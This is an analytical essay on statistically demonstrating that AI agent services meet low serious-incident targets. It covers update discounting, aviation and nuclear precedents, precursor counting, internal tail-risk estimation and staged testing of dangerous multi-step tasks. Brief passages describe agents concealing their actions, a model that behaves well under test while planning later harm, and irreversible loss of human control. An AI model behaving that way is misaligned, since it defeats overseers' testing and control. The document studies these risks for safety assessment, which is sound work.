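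Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the actual behaviour departs from the prediction, and attributes persistent departures to hidden risk levels in the system's data, hardware or model. They prove limits on false alarms and detection delays under stated assumptions. Such a monitor could react to a change before any serious incident occurs. However, it infers risk from unusual behaviour rather than observing harm, so a company would need evidence of how the model's risk levels relate to serious incidents before using them to claim that the incident rate is still below the target.

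## Software updates and how much of the earlier record still counts

A software update can suddenly change an agent service's incident rate. Unlike a gradual drift in use, an update has a date, so the assessor knows which agent-hours came from the old version and has to decide how many of them count for the new one. The standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. Other standards and guidelines accept evidence from before a change, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) reports in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that they don't specify how much weight to give it.

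### If nothing carries over

Under the strict rule, the lowest bound we can put on the incident rate is 3.0 divided by the exposure between updates. If the example service is updated every 30 days, each version runs for 300,000 agent-hours, and the bound is 10 incidents per million agent-hours, ten times the target. After twelve months without a serious incident, the bound on the average rate for the year would be 0.83 per million, but the bound for the current version would still be 10 per million.

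AI developers replace their models quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for roughly a year after the model's release in March 2023. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A company that always switched to the leading model would typically log 490,000 agent-hours on each, which gives a bound of 6.1 incidents per million agent-hours. Companies don't have to switch whenever the lead changes, but they also change prompts and tools while using the same model.

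Self-driving cars have the same problem. In December 2025, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, gave five reasons why a calculation like RAND's may not show that such cars are acceptably safe:

- Every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience.
- Every change in the operating environment may do the same.
- Human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that the baseline is hard to pin down.
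- Companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by counting only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault.
- A good overall rate can hide particular problems, such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

For the first reason alone, much of Waymo's record might not count. The fleet drives about 17 million miles a month, or 3.9 million a week. If Waymo updated its software weekly and miles driven on earlier versions didn't count, a week without a serious crash would give an upper bound of 0.77 per million miles, more than three times the human rate of 0.21. A month on one version without a serious crash would give a bound of 0.18, just below the human rate.

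In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post in the same discussion, Chambers (2025) argues that changing any line of code or neural network parameter invalidates a claim based on safe operating hours. His example is the Cloudflare outage of July 2019, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the internet. Chambers quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees that the assumption that a system doesn't change is normally wrong. Strigini still finds the calculation useful, because if all the evidence is counted and a claim still fails, the claim must be far too optimistic.

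Earlier evidence can still count after an update, although Chambers is right that a small change can do great harm. Salako and colleagues point out that small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically, so the old record remains relevant, though less so, and it is hard to quantify how much less.

### A discount at each update

One method multiplies all earlier exposure by a factor w, between 0 and 1, at every update. If each version logs a clean exposure E, the record just before an update approaches

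E + wE + w²E + … = E/(1 − w)

With monthly updates, the example service gets these results:

| Factor w | Most exposure the record can reach, in agent-hours | Lowest 95% bound, per million | Clean days needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 million | 10 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 million | 5.0 | never |
| 0.8 | 1.5 million | 2.0 | never |
| 0.9 | 3.0 million | 1.0 | 1,890 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 million | 0.5 | 412 |
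| 0.99 | 30 million | 0.1 | 316 |

A factor of 0.9 is barely enough, because the service takes more than five years to reach the target and the next update cuts its exposure to 2.7 million hours. To stay at the target through each update, it needs a factor of about 0.91. Changing the update schedule doesn't help much. Weekly updates would require a factor of about 0.98 and quarterly updates about 0.77, so in both cases roughly a third of the exposure from a year ago must still count.

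As with exponential memory, choosing the discount factor means assuming how fast the incident rate has been rising. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to an 11% rise at every update, or a 3.5-fold rise over twelve updates. Engineers would more likely say that most updates make no difference to safety and an occasional one makes it much worse, which a fixed discount can't represent.

### A probability that the update did harm

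The assessor can instead state a probability p that the update made the system worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case under a condition they call unconditional improvement. It requires that the new version is no less safe than the old one with probability 1 − p, whatever the old version's true rate was. If the old version had a very long clean record, the worst case for the new one follows the earlier two-point formula for a clean window, with 1 − p in place of the prior probability θ. The assessor must also have believed beforehand that each version had some chance of meeting the engineering goal ε. With ε at a hundredth of the target, the formula gives:

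| Probability p that the update did harm | Confidence on the day of the update | Confidence after 30 clean days | Clean days needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 75 |
| 20% | 80% | 84% | 157 |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 297 |

No matter how long the old record is, worst-case confidence on the day of the update can't exceed 1 − p, where p is the probability that the update is harmful. Running without incidents after the update raises that confidence slowly, because in the worst case a harmful update raises the incident rate to just above the target, where a month without an incident is still 74% likely. If harmful updates always raised the rate to ten times the target, 30 days without an incident would raise confidence from 90% to over 99%, but a harmful update would then lead to an average of three incidents a month.

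The old record matters most soon after the change. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) reports the same result. For example, one assessor might have the old record and put p at 10%, while another has no old record and gives the new version even odds of meeting its goal. Their confidence would differ by 40 percentage points on the first day, but by only four after 300 clean days.

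A system that is updated monthly never runs for 300 days between updates. Suppose each update has the same probability p of being harmful, and a harmful update leaves the incident rate just above the target until someone notices. If p is 1%, confidence that the rate is below the target settles at about 97% just before each update and 96% just after. If p is 5%, confidence before each update settles at 85%, and if p is 10%, at 68%. Keeping confidence at 95% or higher throughout requires p to be at most about 1.3%, and at that level about one year in seven would include a harmful update.

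Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues would estimate p, the probability that an update harms safety, from how often similar changes have done so in the past. A company with 20 releases, none of them harmful, could be 95% confident that p is below 14%. It would need about 230 such releases to be equally confident that p is below 1.3%. It would also need a way to recognise a harmful release, which is difficult when serious incidents are rare.

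### When a good old record counts against the new system

Regulators already accept arguments that a new system is at least as safe as an old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites the US rule that lets makers of medical devices show a new device's "substantial equivalence" to one already on the market, and a French rule that a railway must remain at least as safe after changes.

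A small doubt about whether a new system is as reliable as the old one can greatly raise its expected failure probability. If an old reactor protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, and an assessor is 99% sure that its replacement is no worse, the replacement's expected failure probability could be as high as about one in 100. This is because the remaining 1% allows for the possibility that the replacement fails every time. If the assessor could also rule out a replacement more than ten times worse, the worst-case expected failure probability would be only 9% above the old system's.

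Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using what is known about the old system as a prior for the new one, even when the new one is certainly better. For example, suppose the old agent service was equally likely to have a rate of 0.1 or 10 incidents per million hours. With those odds as the prior, 30 clean days would give 95% confidence that the new version meets the target. Suppose also that the update cuts a rate of 10 to 3 and leaves a rate of 0.1 unchanged. The new version is then at least as good in either case, yet 30 clean days give only 70% confidence that it meets the target, because they are much weaker evidence against a rate of 3 than against a rate of 10.

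Salako and colleagues found a stranger effect in an example about self-driving cars. A company has tested its cars in City A and wants to show that they are as safe as human drivers in City B, taking the human rate as one death per 100 million miles. It is 90% sure that the cars meet a goal a hundred times stricter in each city, and 95% sure that they are no less safe in B than in A. With no evidence from City A and no belief about how the cities compare, it would need 75.5 million miles in B without a death to reach 95% confidence. Their formula gives these requirements when City A does count:

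| Miles in City A without a death | Miles needed in City B without a death |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

More clean miles in City A eventually make the requirement for City B harder to meet. Being 95% sure that B is no worse than A leaves open the possibility that the cars are inadequate in B precisely when they are superb in A. More clean miles in A make it more likely that the cars are superb there, so this possibility gets more and more weight in the worst case. If the company were only 80% sure that B is no worse, the miles in A would never reduce the requirement for B.

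Salako and colleagues expect readers to find the worst-case belief absurd. They advise an assessor who does to look for evidence against it and add that evidence to the stated beliefs, rather than pick whichever assumption gives the best result. Unconditional improvement is one such addition. It removes the effect because the new version's chance of being no worse than the old one stays the same however good the old one turns out to be.

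The belief an assessor can defend depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose engineers add an independent monitor to a reactor protection system, and the monitor can only trigger a shutdown. The old system would then have missed every dangerous demand that the new one misses. This supports a belief in unconditional improvement, apart from the chance of an error in the design or analysis. Better development methods support only the weaker belief, because systems built with them are usually better, but this one may be an exception.

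In another example, a new version of reactor protection software is developed with the same design methods as the old version and stronger formal verification. The old version has handled 100 demands without failure, and the claim is that the new version fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Suppose the assessor starts out 70% sure that each version meets its engineering goal, and the new version then handles 10,000 demands without failure. Confidence in the claim is 82% if the assessor is 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, and 86% if the assessor is 99% sure. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that each version meets its goal, the same increase in belief that the new version is no worse adds less than half a percentage point.

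*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a version of this argument for language models. Two earlier models ran safely in production for over a year, and the updated model matches or beats them on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that the updated model is safe too. The paper cautions that such inferences can't guarantee future behaviour. Benchmark scores can at most support the belief that models with such scores are usually no less safe than their predecessors. Retraining can change a model's response to any input, so the updated model may fail on inputs that the earlier ones handled safely.

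### Risk that comes with the change itself

Installing an update can also cause harm, whatever the incident rate is afterwards. A rule change caused the Cloudflare outage, and the company's earlier hours of normal operation did not measure that risk.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, separates state hazard from step hazard, following a distinction Nick Bostrom made in 2014. State hazard accumulates for as long as a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Gan also credits Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) with separating risk that accumulates with time from risk that accumulates with progress. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but the distinction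 also applies to ordinary incidents.

If each update has a probability s of causing a serious incident by itself, the chance of a clean record over exposure T with n updates is

exp(−λT) × (1 − s)ⁿ

A window that covers only one version contains no updates, so it provides evidence about λ but not about s. Twelve monthly updates without such an incident put s below 22% with 95% confidence. Showing that s is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 updates without one, or about 25 years at one update a month. For a service running at a tenth of its target rate, an s of 3% would double the expected number of incidents each month.

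Less frequent updates would give each version a longer window, but they may not reduce the total step hazard. In Gan's model, one large advance in capability carries the same step hazard as many small ones that add up to it, so slowing down only adds months of state hazard. A company that postpones a security fix to avoid interrupting its incident-free window would leave a known fault in the running system.

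### Which changes should restart the window

New model weights can affect every task at once, so they should restart the window unless the company can defend a low p. The same applies to any change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task, even if only one sentence changes. A company that rents its model from a developer should have a contract that fixes the version, because otherwise the developer could change the weights without any entry in the company's log.

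When a company adds a new tool, it can count exposure with that tool separately and keep the earlier record only if it can confine the tool to certain tasks. For example, if only agents on a new invoicing service can make payments, the record for other tasks can continue. But if every agent can make payments, an agent that books meetings could also pay for the room, so the earlier hours of booking meetings no longer count as evidence about that task.

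New users can change the mix of tasks even when the software stays the same, and the assessor can calculate how this affects the bound. Suppose payments made up 5% of 3.0 million clean agent-hours, and new customers raise their share to 30%. In the worst case, all the risk lies in payments. The record contains only 150,000 hours of them, so their incident rate could be as high as 20 per million hours, and the bound for the new mix is 30% of that, or 6.0 per million. In general, the new bound equals the old one multiplied by the largest factor by which any task's share has grown. The record provides no bound for a kind of task that never appeared in it.

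By the same arithmetic, a company benefits from testing its system on harder work than customers will give it. Salako and colleagues show that if the risky kinds of demand were more common in testing than in service, the failure rate in service should be no higher than in testing. This requires that demands of each kind are alike in testing and service, and that the engineers have correctly judged which kinds are risky.

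Such corrections are possible only if the log has enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a log that stores the software version and operating conditions with every decision of a car's safety monitor. If an agent's log holds equivalent records, an assessor can later pick out the hours that match a new configuration.

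The company can also keep most customers on the old version while the new one builds its own record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose staged releases of this kind for new systems. If the new version had ten times the target incident rate but handled only a tenth of the traffic, it would cause an incident every 100 days on average instead of every ten. With that share of the traffic, building the record would also take ten times as long.

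### What regression tests can add

Regression tests repeat earlier tasks on a new version to check that nothing has got worse. They can't replace the observation window. If the company replays 100,000 agent-hours in a sandbox without a serious incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 30 per million agent-hours.

Their main use is to lower p. If a harmful update has a probability d of failing the tests and a harmless one always passes, a pass reduces p to

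p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p starts at 10%, tests that catch half of all harmful updates lower it to 5.3%, and tests that catch 80% lower it to 2.2%. To reach the 1.3% that monthly updates require, the tests would have to catch 88%. The company could measure d by building deliberately damaged versions and counting how many fail the tests. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 88%, all of 25 such versions would have to fail, and the result would cover only the kinds of damage the engineers thought of. If engineers keep adjusting a new version until it passes, d falls, because they may remove the symptoms the tests detect without fixing the fault.

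The company can also compare how often the old and new versions have milder incidents on the same tasks. If these normally occur 50 times per million hours, a replay of 100,000 hours would produce five on average. An alarm set at ten or more incidents would have a false alarm rate of about 3%, but it would detect a doubling of the incident rate only 54% of the time. With 500,000 hours and an alarm at 34 or more, the false alarm rate would be about 5%, and the test would detect a doubling about 99% of the time. The longer replay equals 50 days of the service's normal work, but the company can run it in parallel before any customer uses the new version.

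## Targets too low for any window to demonstrate

The example service needs 300 clean days to show that it has fewer than one serious incident per million agent-hours. Some industries set targets a thousand times lower. American guidance for civil airliners requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that this target is met takes 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

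The target is reasonable. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. A 10% chance implies about 100 million hours of flight. Even if no failure occurred, the fleet would retire with a thirtieth of the failure-free hours needed to show that it had met its target.

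### Exposure that nobody can divide

An AI service running 10 million agent-hours a day, a thousand times the size of the example service, could log 3 billion hours in 300 days. This works only if more agents really mean more exposure.

Running more agents doesn't shorten the window for a catastrophe that would strike a whole society at once, because only one society is exposed to it. Showing that its rate is below 1 in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years without one. If the catastrophe would stay within one country, and countries were independent, it would still take 150 years across 200 countries.

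Ten years without a catastrophe would put the upper bound at 0.3 catastrophes a year. A society exactly at the target has a 99.9% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a society with a hundred times the permitted risk has a 90% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the two. If the catastrophe would leave nobody to record it, people will only ever see a clean record, however high the risk is.

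### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini start from the principle that engineers who quantify the other risks of an aircraft or a reactor must also quantify the risk from its software. Somebody then has to demonstrate that the software meets its numerical target.

Their next premise is that software fails when particular combinations of events trigger design faults. Engineers can build a mechanical part to withstand more stress than it will meet in service, and test it under that higher stress. Software usually has no comparable stress factor, so passing a harder test doesn't imply a margin of safety in normal use.

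They then examine each kind of evidence that might support a very low failure rate:

- **Failure-free operation.** With no prior knowledge, a clean period gives only an even chance of another equally long one. Stronger priors help only if they already contain the conclusion. Suppose an assessor wants an even chance that a system will survive a million hours, after only 1,000 clean hours of testing. One gamma prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837 hours, but it already puts the chance at 46% before any testing.
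- **Finding and fixing faults.** In one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less.
- **The developer's methods.** If 20 earlier products all met the target, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 95% that the next one will, but few developers could show that even one earlier product had reached such a low failure rate.
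- **Formal proof.** A proof can contain errors, and it applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but they don't think it helps enough. A good development record gives a better prior for interpreting a clean test, yet the combined evidence still falls well short of demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that even if a developer achieved such a rate, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

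The argument is strongest against claims based on testing. It assumes that nobody has good grounds for a very optimistic prior, and that assumption is less certain for small, simple programs. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit for all software. They also thought that good development practice is evidence for the probability that software is perfect, not for any particular failure rate. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but an assessor who relies on such tests has to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results.

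### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They take a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Their earlier version, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), describes a test with a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1% chance of accepting one ten times worse. That test would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

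They next ask whether a model of how software improves could shorten the test. For six experimental programs, they assumed that the failure rate would keep falling by the same factor with each repair. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Redundancy seems more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

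To justify the lower figure, somebody has to show that joint failures are as rare as independence implies, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If each version failed once per 100,000 hours and two versions failed together once per 10 million hours, a century-long test would have a 92% chance of producing no joint failures, even though they were about a thousand times as common as independence implies. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. A company faces the same difficulty if it relies on a second AI model to catch the first one's mistakes, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

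They assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, but a developer can now run many copies of an AI model at once. A million copies would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. They also make an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown program might qualify, but an agent that works all day in a changing environment is much harder to simulate accurately.

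### How aviation certifies aircraft anyway

Authorities have approved airliners that depend on software without requiring 340,000 years of incident-free operation. The industry's software guideline, DO-178B, prescribes development practices and documentation rather than numerical limits for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini report that its drafters examined the methods for estimating such errors and found none they could trust.

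The aircraft's design provides the rest of the evidence. The FAA (1988), the US aviation regulator, tells engineers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however improbable, and to ensure that the aircraft can still land safely. It uses numerical probabilities to support experienced judgement and to supplement other analyses and tests. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), likewise says its methods supplement engineering and operational judgement.

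This answers the claim that a regulator can never approve a system without first observing its failure rate, but it doesn't show that the software meets 10⁻⁹. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who headed avionics at the British aviation authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can demonstrate such a low rate, and they complain that people now cite that argument to defend certifying software without demonstrating it. They would rather have the authority state how much confidence the evidence supports and let society decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

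I think the aviation reply is weaker for AI agents. It is most convincing when designs are simple, change in small steps and keep critical functions separate, so that engineers can trace what happens when a part fails. Nobody can yet trace a large language model's behaviour this way, and retraining the model once can change all of that behaviour.

### Numerical targets in other industries and for AI

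Aviation's target is not the strictest. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour. The table compares several requirements with the benchmarks for cars and the example service:

| Requirement or benchmark | Limit | Clean record needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Processor for urban trains | 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 trillion hours |
| Catastrophic failure condition in a civil airliner | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |
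| Protection system of the UK EPR, a reactor proposed in 2011 | 10⁻⁹ per demand | 3 billion demands |
| Protection system of Sizewell B, an older British reactor | 10⁻⁷ per demand | 30 million demands |
| Best figure British guidelines let nuclear software claim | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| RAND's human death rate, at 25 miles per hour | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 11 million hours |
| Example agent service | 10⁻⁶ per agent-hour | 3 million agent-hours |

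The British guidelines cap the reliability anyone may claim for software, so a plant that needs a lower failure probability has to get it from separate safety mechanisms. An agent company could try the same approach. Suppose 300 days without a serious incident, with a safeguard switched off, show that its agents cause fewer than one per million hours. Suppose also that the safeguard catches all of 3,000 staged incidents, which shows that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Together these results suggest a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 90% confidence, if real incidents are as easy to catch as staged ones.

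No leading developer of general-purpose AI appears to have adopted a numerical limit on its rate of serious incidents, and no regulator appears to have set one for such models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for a model's capabilities but not for how often it may cause harm. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models leaves developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The incident laws in Europe, California and New York define which events count as serious but don't limit how many may occur.

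Self-driving cars are a partial exception. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. Demonstrating that rate from mileage alone would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

### Counting precursors

When serious incidents are too rare to count, an assessor can count precursors, which are milder events that could have become serious. An attempted deletion that a safeguard stopped is one example. If precursors occur at a rate ρ and a share r of them become serious incidents, then

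λ = ρ × r

Suppose the example service has one precursor a day, or one per 10,000 agent-hours. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour, fewer than one in 100,000 precursors can become serious. If the company has seen N precursors in T agent-hours and none became serious, the 95% upper bound on r is 3.0/N. Multiplying this by the observed precursor rate, N/T, gives 3.0/T, which is the same bound the company would get from T agent-hours without a serious incident. Counting precursors therefore doesn't tighten the bound if r has to be estimated from the same record.

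Counting precursors helps only if the company learns r, the fraction of precursors that become serious incidents, somewhere other than in service. The company could stage 300,000 precursors in simulation and check that none becomes serious, whereas waiting for that many in service would take over 800 years. It then has to assume that r is the same in simulation as in service.

That ratio can change even when the company makes real improvements. Suppose another service has 1,000 precursors per million agent-hours. Of these, 990 are simple slips that never cause serious harm. In the other ten, an agent conceals its actions, and one of these ten causes serious harm. The ratio is one serious incident per 1,000 precursors. Engineers then eliminate the slips, and precursors fall by 99%. Applying the old ratio now gives an estimate of one serious incident per 100 million agent-hours, but the true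 rate is still one per million. An assessor can avoid this error by using a separate ratio for each kind of precursor, though each ratio then needs its own evidence.

### Estimating rare failures from inside the model

Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding any input that causes it. The assessor specifies a distribution of inputs and a detector, which is a neural network that outputs 1 if the model's action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise.

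The model and detector together form one large network, which might never output a 1 even when run on billions of sampled inputs. Instead of sampling, the assessor describes the input distribution with a simple form, such as a multivariate normal distribution, and then calculates which distribution of that form best matches the values in the next layer. Repeating this through every layer gives an estimated probability that the final output is 1.

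The center illustrates how such an estimate can reach tiny probabilities with a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is independently active for one input in 100, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one input in a million is an unusual kind of request that activates all 20, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness, a reliance on independence, in redundant software.

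The estimate also applies only to the chosen inputs. If attackers send a dangerous kind of request 100 times as often as the assessor assumed, the true probability could be 100 times the estimate. To compare the estimate with an incident rate, the assessor has to multiply it by the number of inputs per hour. An agent that processes 1,000 inputs an hour would need a probability below 10⁻¹² per input to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

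The method is attractive mainly because it might expose a model that behaves well in tests but plans to cause harm later. Such a model may occasionally mistake a test for real use, too rarely for sampling to find but often enough to raise its estimated probability of harm above that of a harmless model. The method is still a research proposal. The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods have not outperformed importance sampling, which tests suspect inputs more often than they would occur and then corrects for the difference. The center also does not know how to build a detector that catches catastrophes reliably without ruling out useful models.

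### Testing a dangerous task in stages

For a dangerous task with several steps, testers can start an agent at each step instead of waiting for it to complete them all. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what it proves if the agent fails every time. They reanalyse tests of two Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Testers set up the situation at the start of each milestone and ran each model from there ten times without help. Each model failed all 40 of its attempts.

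The calculation finds the most dangerous agent that could plausibly produce this record. At 97.5% confidence, the record can't rule out an agent with a success probability p at each milestone if (1 − p)⁴⁰ is at least 2.5%, so p could be as high as 8.8%. How dangerous such an agent is depends on what it loses when it fails.

If every failure erases all progress, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row. The chance of doing so from a given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. In B attempts, each at one milestone, a run of four successes can start at B − 3 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This bound stays below 1 in 100 for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation extends the limit to 185.

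If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. The limit of 1 in 100 then holds for only 10 attempts. With 169 attempts, the agent would have a better than 99.9% chance of completing the task. An assessor who wrongly assumes that failures erase progress could therefore approve an agent that is almost certain to succeed.

The gap widens for longer campaigns. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that showing the chance of completion is below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't. The limit applies to a single campaign, so if 1,000 users each ran a campaign with a 1% chance of success, ten would succeed on average.

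All these results assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The tests can't check this. Suppose 8.8% of users find a prompt that makes every attempt succeed. A test that starts afresh with a random user each time would still show an 8.8% success rate at each milestone, but the chance of completing all four in four attempts would be 8.8%, not 6 in 100,000. The agent might also skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite research by Højmark and others in which estimates built from milestones sometimes understated how often agents completed the whole task.
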